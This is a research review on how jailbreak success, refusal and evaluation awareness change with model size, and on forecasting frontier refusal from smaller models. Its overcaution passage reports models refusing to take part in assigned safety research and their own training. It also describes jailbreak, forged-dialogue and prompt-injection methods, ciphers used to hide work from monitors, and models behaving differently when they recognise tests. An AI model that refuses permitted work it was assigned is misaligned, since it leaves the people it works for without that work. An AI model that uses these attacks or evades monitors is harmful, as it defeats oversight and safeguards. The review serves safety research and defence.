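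Confusion is a more likely explanation for some results in *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025), which put harmful requests inside a role-play jailbreak. Among Qwen2.5 models, 50% of replies were safe at 0.5 billion parameters, 2% to 6% at sizes from 3 to 32 billion, and 72% at 72 billion. The smallest model probably often failed to play the role or write a coherent harmful answer, since it is unlikely to have had much better safety training than the 32-billion-parameter model. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the share of safe replies fell steadily from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 26% at 32 billion.

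This kind of protection disappears once a model can follow the attack, even if its safety training has not changed.

### Attacks that work better on larger models

Sachdeva and colleagues also designed an attack that asks a harmless question and then asks for a contrasting answer that is harmful. They compared smaller and larger models in five families: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion), Phi-3 (mini and medium) and OpenAI's GPT models. The attack succeeded more often on the larger models, by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on three sets of 50 requests.

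A difference of 10 points is only five requests out of 50, so the result for any one pair could be due to chance. The agreement between families is more convincing. Sachdeva and colleagues think larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, but they did not test this separately.

Greater capability can also help a model resist an attack. When the researchers told models to work out the intent of a request before answering, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to zero on GPT-4o, but only from 58% to 13% on the much smaller Phi-3-mini. It also fell to zero on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, so the benefit does not depend on size alone.

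Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, inserted forged earlier turns into a conversation, so the model appeared to have said things it had not. One version of the attack also makes the model complete a word-substitution task before it answers. The table gives this version's success rate on two sets of harmful requests.

| Smaller and larger model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
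|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | 65.4% → 73.5% | 57.0% → 73.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 and 27 billion | 28.7% → 39.4% | 34.5% → 35.2% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 27.9% → 52.8% | 46.4% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | 60.2% → 22.5% | 57.9% → 30.0% |

Only the Llama 3.1 family shows a clear rise on both sets. The increases for Gemma 2 and GPT-4o nearly vanish on HEx-PHI, and the larger Llama 3 model was far more resistant than the smaller one. Meng and colleagues suggest that the larger Llama 3 model had newer safety training, since its training data runs to December 2023 and the smaller model's only to March 2023. Their analysis relies on the assumption that a developer trains all models in a family to refuse in the same way. If that is wrong for Llama 3, it may be wrong for the other families too.

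Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic researchers described in 2024, fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. It too exploits an ability, in this case learning from examples in the prompt. If larger models learn more readily this way, the attack should work better on them, unless their safety training is also stronger.

### The jailbreak tax

Models can lose accuracy when they answer under a jailbreak, as GPT-4o did in Souly and colleagues' tests. This loss is called the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues summarise earlier research on eight attacks, which found taxes ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%. That research covered Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it did not establish whether the tax would remain as high on more capable models.

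Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The jailbreaks came from academic papers, professional red-teamers and people who had reported weaknesses to Anthropic for a reward. Nineteen used ciphers, and the others used methods such as role-play and optimised suffixes. The researchers applied them to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly about biology. Because the questions were harmless, the researchers could measure accuracy without asking for dangerous information.

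An attacker would try to get the best answer from a jailbroken model, so the team tried ten ways of asking each question, such as telling the model to decode the text first. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they kept the best result. They then calculated the tax as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

The table averages the results over the five benchmarks and, for the jailbroken models, over all the jailbreaks.

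| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

A jailbreak tax measured on a weak model understates what an attacker can get from a strong one. Applying Haiku 4.5's tax to Opus 4.6 at maximum effort predicts a score of 83.6% × (1 − 0.331), or about 56%. The jailbroken model scored 76.5%, higher than Sonnet 4.5's score without a jailbreak.

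The tax also understates how much ability Haiku lost, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, guessing would score about 25%. Jailbreaks lowered Haiku's accuracy from 64.6% to 39.1%, which removed about 64% of its advantage over guessing. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fell from 92.4% to 87.3% and lost about 8% of its advantage.

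More accurate answers can offset some of the benefit of refusing more often. Suppose Haiku complied with 10% of jailbroken requests and answered 40.8% of those correctly. An attacker would then get correct help with about 4.1% of requests. Opus, at 76.5% accuracy, would have to comply with no more than 5.3% of requests to keep that figure as low.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark needed, the researchers compared models' accuracy when they answered immediately with their accuracy when they reasoned first. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on the biology questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and by 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Across models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

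Even the strongest model, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, saw its score fall from 97.0% to 73.2% on a benchmark of questions about multi-step DNA cloning. The researchers consider the link with reasoning suggestive, because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and question length.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of attack. The loss from complex ciphers shrank gradually as models improved, while the loss from role-play and similar attacks dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Optimised suffixes caused almost no loss on any model. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets past safety classifiers, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models, it got 92% to 100% of exchanges past Anthropic's classifiers.

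Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more when it acts as an agent. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks, and it could use tools and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, depending on the jailbreak.

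The agent test is hard to interpret because, under the cipher jailbreaks, the agent reverted to plain text in roughly a quarter to three quarters of its turns. An attacker would want it to stay in cipher throughout, to hide its work from a monitor. A monitor would probably have caught these attacks, but a better-designed attack might also have reduced accuracy less.

The study covers one developer's models and assumes that jailbreaking reduces performance on harmless and harmful questions by a similar amount. It measures how well a jailbroken model answers, not how often a jailbreak succeeds. Anthropic's classifiers stop most of these jailbreaks.

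Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They say a risk assessment should assume that the tax reduces the benefit to attackers only if tests of the particular model, jailbreak and task support it. This seems sensible because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces accuracy the least, so the average tax is a poor guide to the worst case.

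### Does refusal carry over from chat to agents?

A chatbot usually prevents the harm by refusing in words, but Arena's tests of open models showed that an agent may already have acted by the time it refuses.

Agents can also refuse legitimate work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. They cited concerns about its direction or scope, or about helping to train themselves.

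The models were working in an automated loop, and some that had refused at first began to comply after they failed to exit the loop without attempting the task. Refusal rates showed no clear relation to how much autonomy the models had.

After a refusal in a chat, the user has to decide whether to ask again, but an agent's software may keep prompting the model automatically. Repeated prompts give the model more chances to comply, although having its earlier refusals in context may help it keep refusing.

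How often a model refuses requests in chat is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent. A direct test would give the model the same requests in both settings and record its actions as well as its words.

### Do more capable models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model refuses more when it recognises a test, its measured refusal rate will be higher than its rate in real use. If only large models do this, the error will affect only their results.

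*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' ability to detect when they are being tested consistently improves with size, following a power law. The paper covers models including Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

A broader study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found that size has only a weak effect on how well models distinguish test conversations from real ones when asked. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with up to 2 billion parameters were near chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17. The two studies are compatible, because the effect of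 size can be consistent but small.

Some models seem to recognise tests only because they respond to the format of the prompt. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format did not reveal whether they came from a test, the best score fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost exactly chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models rely on format, while larger ones often reason about the context. The largest model in that study had only about 14 billion parameters, so the change may look different at frontier scale.

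A model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reply. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The models' internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of this. Counting a model's remarks about tests can therefore miss much of what it detects.

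Recognition of tests does not always rise from one frontier model to the next. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports recognition rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. But the UK AI Security Institute found that the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. Both models could tell tests from real use when asked.

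### Does recognising a test increase refusal?

Fan and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated, then repeated their role-play jailbreak. The table shows how the share of safe replies changed.

| Model | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 72% | 100% |
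| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 5% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 55% | 100% |

The effect grew with size in the Qwen2.5 family, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed little, so size is not the only factor. The experiment also does not show what happens when a model infers on its own that it is being tested. The message described the evaluation's purpose, scoring and possible consequences, which could have encouraged caution. Qwen2.5-14B became noticeably safer, although its written reasoning mentioned the evaluation in only 1% of cases.

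Nayan and colleagues found that average compliance with harmful requests across 35 open models fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both statements may have made the models more cautious by suggesting that the stakes were high, whether or not the models treated the situation as a test.

Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model that recognises a test may help with a harmful request more readily if it sees no real consequences. They found that the effect of test awareness on safety differed between models.

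Whether a model refuses may also depend on how its reasoning describes the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. The description itself may have had a much smaller effect. In a more controlled comparison from the same paper, keeping a sentence about a safety test in the model's reasoning, instead of cutting it, raised refusal by only 3.9 points.

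Test recognition and refusal can also rely on some of the same neurons. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified thousands of neurons associated with remarks about tests in the open model QwQ-32B. Suppressing these neurons almost eliminated the remarks and also reduced refusal. The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusal, while about half of it arose because the same neurons contributed directly to the refusal direction.

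This complicates experiments that suppress a model's recognition of tests to see how it would behave in real use, since suppressing it may weaken refusal directly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests sometimes made harmful actions more likely. Hobbhahn also reports more covert harmful behavior after such interventions. These results are a reason for concern about frontier models, but they are about harmful actions and do not show how much test recognition increases refusal of harmful requests.

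Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

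## Can trends measured on small models forecast frontier refusal?

Trends measured on small models give only rough forecasts of how larger models respond to jailbreaks. In the three forecasts worked out below from Pal's results, the predicted success rate is 1.3 to 2.6 times the measured one. Forecasts improve when they start from measurements of the frontier model itself, but they then no longer rely mainly on the small models.

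### Drawing a line through two small models

Pal tested three sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama, so we can forecast the largest model's result from the two smaller ones and check the answer. A straight line through the success rates themselves would eventually fall below zero. It is better to draw the line through their log-odds, against the logarithm of model size:

slope = (log-odds of model 2 − log-odds of model 1) ÷ log₁₀(size 2 ÷ size 1)

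forecast log-odds = log-odds of model 2 + slope × log₁₀(size 3 ÷ size 2)

Attacks using jailbreak templates succeeded 70.8% of the time on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 51.2% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter one. In log-odds, success fell from 0.89 to 0.05, or by 0.73 for each tenfold increase in size. The largest model is about ten times larger than the 7-billion-parameter one, so extending the trend in a straight line gives log-odds of −0.69 for it, or a success rate of 33%.

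| Large model | Rates on the two small models | Forecast | Range from chance alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 70.8%, 51.2% | 33% | 25–43% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 65.6%, 53.8% | 22% | 10–43% | 17.4% |

The ranges are 95% intervals that account only for the limited number of requests, 400 per model.

The Qwen forecast is too far off to be due to chance. Size may matter more among larger models than among smaller ones, or Pal's switch from local to hosted models may have caused the extra fall. A line fitted to two local models cannot account for that switch.

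The Llama forecast is much closer, but it could easily have missed. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 3 to 70 billion parameters is almost three times as long as the step from 1 to 3 billion, so the forecast magnifies small errors. It would have been 38% if 20 more of the 400 attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model had succeeded, and 12% if 20 fewer had. The large model also belongs to a different Llama generation from the small ones.

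A straight line fits any two points exactly, so two models provide no evidence that the trend is straight. The forecast for a much larger model can also depend heavily on which two are chosen. A hypothetical Qwen2.5 model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, would have a predicted success rate of 14% using the line through the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, but 0.6% using the line through the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models.

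One model family's trend line also doesn't reliably predict rates in another family. The Qwen line gives about 56% for a model the size of Phi-3.5-mini, but Phi-3.5-mini's measured rate was 25.4%.

### Starting from the frontier model's own refusals

A trend line fitted against model size can't produce a forecast for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google has not disclosed the model's size. The forecast can instead use the small models' average shift under the templates, as it did for the large Qwen and Llama models. Gemini's rate on plain requests was 1.8%, or −4.00 in log-odds. Adding the average shift of 2.33 gives −1.67, or a forecast of about 16%. The measured rate under the templates was 9.4%.

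Chance could account for this error. A rate of 1.8% is only about seven successes in 400 requests, so the forecast could range from roughly 8% to 28%. Mistakes by the judge could matter too. If Pal's assumed error rates are right, Gemini's plain rate falls to 0.9% and the small models' average shift rises to 2.59. The forecast is then 11%, close to the corrected measurement of 9.4%.

This method has an advantage over the line because the plain rate already reflects Gemini's size, training and hosting, so the small models have to predict only the effect of the templates. But a tester who can send Gemini 400 plain requests can usually send 400 jailbreaks too, and measure the result directly. The forecast is most useful when jailbreak attempts would be costly or might get the tester's account suspended.

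The shift also applies only to the attack that produced it. Supplying the start of Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers moved its log-odds by about 11, so a forecast based on the templates' shift of 2.33 would have been badly wrong.

### The capability gap between attacker and target

Size is a crude measure of what a model can do. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) instead measures capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. It also accounts for the capability of the attacker, which in its experiments is another language model.

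The team fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would not refuse to write jailbreaks, then used them as attackers. The fine-tuning changed the models' exam scores by at most 4 percentage points. The team tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The attackers used up to four methods. Two revised a prompt in response to feedback, one used a list of persuasion strategies, and one built up to the request over several turns. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and an attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the team kept the result of the most successful method.

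Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues defined a capability gap and fitted a line for each target:

capability gap = log-odds of attacker's exam score − log-odds of target's exam score

log-odds of attack success = k × capability gap + b

The number k sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and b is the log-odds of success for an attacker as capable as the target. Converting the line back into percentages gives an S-shaped curve. The table shows what the fitted values for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (k = 2.05, b = 2.83) imply.

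| Attacker's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (same as the target) | 0 | 94% |
| 39% | −1 | 69% |
| 19% | −2 | 22% |

Safety training can affect attack success more than the capability gap between attacker and target does. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the intercept b is −4.15, so an equally capable attacker would succeed on only about 2% of requests, although the curve fits that model poorly.

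The team also looked at the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target. This rate fell gradually as the target's exam score approached the strongest attacker's score of 62%, and rapidly once the target scored higher. The curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83).

That figure excludes the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which were far more resistant than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues think that Llama 2's tendency to over-refuse and Llama 3's adversarial training may be responsible. Excluding these models makes sense when describing a typical model, but a forecaster would not know whether a new frontier model was typical. A developer that invests heavily in safety training is more likely to produce an exception.

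Panfilov's team fitted a curve to each family of open models, then compared each curve with results for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which they had left out of the fit. The Qwen2.5 curve came closest. This is the best evidence so far that a trend in open models can forecast how often attacks succeed on frontier models.

The evidence is still limited because the curve does not come from small models alone. The Qwen2.5 family includes models of up to 72 billion parameters. The team also identified Qwen2.5 as the best guide only after comparing several families with the results. A forecaster who had not seen the results could reasonably have chosen Llama 3, whose curve gives lower success rates for the same gap.

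The team's individual curves fit the closed models only loosely. R² was 0.29 for OpenAI's o3, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.47 for o4-mini, compared with 0.62 to 0.82 for the Qwen2.5 models. Every attacker scored lower on the exam than these closed targets, so the data cover only the lower part of the S-shaped curve.

On a second set of requests, all about catastrophic harms, attackers succeeded more often, but the curve kept its S shape. Stronger attack methods also kept working across larger gaps. A forecaster can therefore take the curve's general shape from open models, but needs some results for the particular attack and requests to estimate a success rate.

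### Are human attackers losing ground?

Panfilov and colleagues represented a human attacker by an exam score of 89.8% and used their curves to predict that people would succeed less and less often as future models overtook them. Results from 2026 support the direction of this forecast but give less support to its explanation.

In the closest test, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained a model to attack other models by competing against defenders that were learning at the same time. They compared it with people who had entered a 2025 prompt injection competition. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. It is related to jailbreaking, but the agent has to ignore a third party's instructions instead of refusing its user.

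Against GPT-5.1, an ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the human attackers when it could not practise on the target, and better when it could. GPT-Red did best. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks on the newer GPT-5.6, none worked.

The replay is weak evidence that people can no longer break the model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the human attackers had no chance to adapt their own attacks to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

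The experiment also shows a limitation of the capability gap. Specialised training turned GPT-5.5 into GPT-Red, a much better attacker, but a general knowledge exam would not necessarily reveal the improvement. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their framework might miss such a jump.

Weak attackers can also do well if they have a good target to practise on. The 8-billion-parameter model that practised on gpt-oss-120b wrote attacks that also worked on GPT-5. This shows that a large capability gap need not protect the target, but it does not give the attacker's usual success rate, because the researchers sent GPT-5 only the best attacks.

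People still break frontier systems, as Gray Swan's competitions and the GAO's covert tests showed. In FAR.AI's tests, most of an experienced attacker's jailbreaks were universal on Grok 4.5, while none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This contrast is more plausibly due to differences in the providers' safeguards than in the models' general ability. The best-defended systems do seem to be getting harder for people to break, but a provider cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer from human attackers.

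### Predicting from models that behave alike

Another approach looks for models that give similar answers, regardless of their size or exam scores. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested this on 79 models, from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers sent each model the same prompts and used a separate program to convert every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Models whose replies have similar numbers lie close together on a map. To predict how easy a new model is to jailbreak, the researchers send it a few prompts, find its place on the map and look at the known jailbreak success rates for nearby models.

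The team repeatedly chose 50 models at random to build the predictor and tested it on the other 29. The most accurate version combined the new model's place on the map, its own results on the few prompts, and an adjustment for how difficult those prompts were. With five prompts, its predictions differed from the rate on all 2,622 attacks by 10.8 percentage points on average. A method that used the difficulty adjustment without the map was off by 12.5 points.

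The map helps most when a tester has very little data. With five prompts, combining the map with the new model's own results reduced the average error by 5.2 points compared with using those results alone. With 50 prompts, it reduced the error by only 0.3 points.

An error of about 11 points is small enough to distinguish a model that complies with 20% of attacks from one that complies with 70%, but far too large for a frontier model whose true rate is 2%. That error was measured using a keyword judge. Errors were smaller with a language model as judge, partly because the attack success rates were lower.

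The most resistant models may have few close neighbours, which would make them especially hard for this method to place. When Helm and colleagues sorted their 82 models into three groups, 67 fell into one group that included most providers and levels of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in a group of three models that stood out for their low success rates and distinctive refusals.

The team divided the models at random, so the predictor could learn from large and closed models as well as small ones. They did not test whether small models alone could predict the larger ones, which matters most here.

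Harmless prompts placed models on the map about as accurately as prompts from a typical harmful category. If this also holds for newer systems, outsiders could make a first estimate of a system's position without sending its provider any harmful prompts.

The same team tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Attack success ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across these prompts. A forecast for a model would therefore need to specify its system prompt as well as its weights.

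### Forecasting rare failures

A frontier model may refuse every request in a test and still fail occasionally among billions of real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures from a much smaller test. The researchers measure the probability, however small, that the model gives a harmful reply to each prompt. They then extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.

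Their method assumes that the highest probability, p, among n prompts follows a power law:

−ln(p) = C × n^(−d)

The constants C and d come from the test. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so −ln(p) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 100,000 will have about a 2% chance.

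Jones's team at Anthropic tried this on two Claude 3 generation models and their base versions, with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 34% of forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, instead of just the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

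To save computation, the team mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

These forecasts extend from a few prompts to many, but not from one model to another. They also depend on future prompts resembling the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their approach after each failure. Feng and colleagues extrapolate from a few attempts to many, but their method is also limited to a single target because it needs results for each combination of attack, model and judge.

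When the probability for a single prompt is very low, even measuring it is difficult. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have a 95% chance of producing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way around this. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, collect replies from the altered version, and correct for the change by giving each reply a weight:

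weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ probability of the reply from the altered model

This technique lets researchers estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from only 500 replies. Outsiders can use it on open models of any size, but only the developer has the access needed to use it on a closed frontier model.

Finding realistic examples of rare failures remains hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating such examples and reports that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline. The baseline samples from the model until it has enough genuine examples, then fine-tunes the model on them.

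### Forecasting from the previous frontier model

A developer can also use its last frontier model to help forecast the next one's behavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took OpenAI users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

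In a study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of bad behavior whose rate in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. The conversations were ordinary, so the result does not show how well the method would predict resistance to determined attackers.

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's private conversations. They could replay public ones, but OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures or failure rates as current use.

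## When do small-model results mislead threat assessments?

Small-model results mislead a threat assessment when the assessor treats a compliance rate as a measure of danger. An attacker gains little from a model that complies but can't answer correctly. A model that nearly always refuses can still be dangerous if it is capable of giving expert answers and the attacker can keep trying. The assessor therefore needs to estimate both how likely a model is to comply and how much its answer would help the attacker.

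### Compliance and the value of the answer

The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected help = P(model complies) × value of the answer, given that it complies

The value could be the probability that the answer is correct. An assessor should measure this probability under the same attack, because a jailbreak can make a model less accurate.

In an invented example, a small model complies with 60% of jailbroken requests and can correctly answer 10% of them. A frontier system complies with 2% and can correctly answer 80%. On a single attempt, the small model correctly answers 6% of requests and the frontier system 1.6%, so the small model looks almost four times as dangerous.

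Repeated attempts change the comparison. Asking again gives a model another chance to comply, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge. If attempts are independent, the share of requests that get correct help within N attempts is:

P(correct help within N attempts) = [1 − (1 − c)^N] × k

Here c is the chance of compliance on each attempt and k is the share of requests to which the model knows the answer.

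| Attempts per request | Small model | Frontier system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 69.4% |

The frontier system overtakes the small model on the seventh attempt, while the small model can never exceed 10%. If the provider closed the attacker's account after five attempts, the small model would remain more useful. The frontier system's figures would also be lower if it refused some requests every time. But nine in ten of the small model's answers are wrong, so an attacker who can't recognise a correct answer would gain less from it than the table suggests.

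### The safety gap in Llama models

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), FAR.AI researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They multiplied each model's compliance rate by its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology to get its "effective dangerous capability". The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

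The team measured compliance by sending each model 283 questions about biological weapons and using StrongREJECT to judge the replies. They measured knowledge with the multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, which are harmless in themselves. They recorded which of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, so even a model that would have refused to answer received a score.

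The researchers removed the safeguards by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by editing the weights to eliminate the refusal direction. For the largest model, they could only fine-tune a compressed copy.

Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions when their safeguards were in place. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but barely affected accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

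If every model without safeguards complied 95% of the time, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. These figures understate the difference in knowledge, because guessing among four options would score 25%. The smallest model scores 30 percentage points above guessing, and the largest 60.

With safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for most of the models and was roughly constant across sizes because refusal improved along with knowledge. Someone who tested only the released models would have seen little sign that the larger ones could do more harm.

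The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards. Tests of the three smaller models would not have predicted this. Size is probably not the reason, because the 405-billion-parameter model rarely complied. Pal found that an earlier model of the same size, Llama 3.1, complied with only 3.4% of plain requests. The newer model's training may therefore be responsible, although the two studies used different requests.

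Fine-tuning also made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal direction caused little loss. Tests on a small model fine-tuned to comply may therefore understate the danger of a large one, because the small model knows less and is damaged more by the fine-tuning.

The product is only a rough estimate of correct help because multiplying the two averages assumes that compliance and knowledge are unrelated. A model might comply mainly with questions it can answer, or mainly with those it can't. Dombrowski and colleagues also caution that a model may know less about dangerous questions than about the harmless ones in the exam. They found a widening safety gap in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the only two model families they tested.

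### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI set refusals aside in its August 2025 assessment of gpt-oss-120b, because a determined attacker can retrain the released model.

OpenAI's assessment assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while preserving the model's general ability. The team then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

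Refusal can hide a model's ability. In one biology test, the released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the additional training, it exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser.

The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training helped only slightly. Without hints, every model tested, including o3, scored 0% in simulated computer networks. The gpt-oss models failed mostly because of general weaknesses as agents, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

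OpenAI also estimated that the model would need about 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system would probably be deterred.

Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, though the two scored about the same on average on external biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

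OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate its marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. On most biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI did not retrain the other models to be as dangerous as possible, so the comparison probably overstates how much danger the retrained gpt-oss added.

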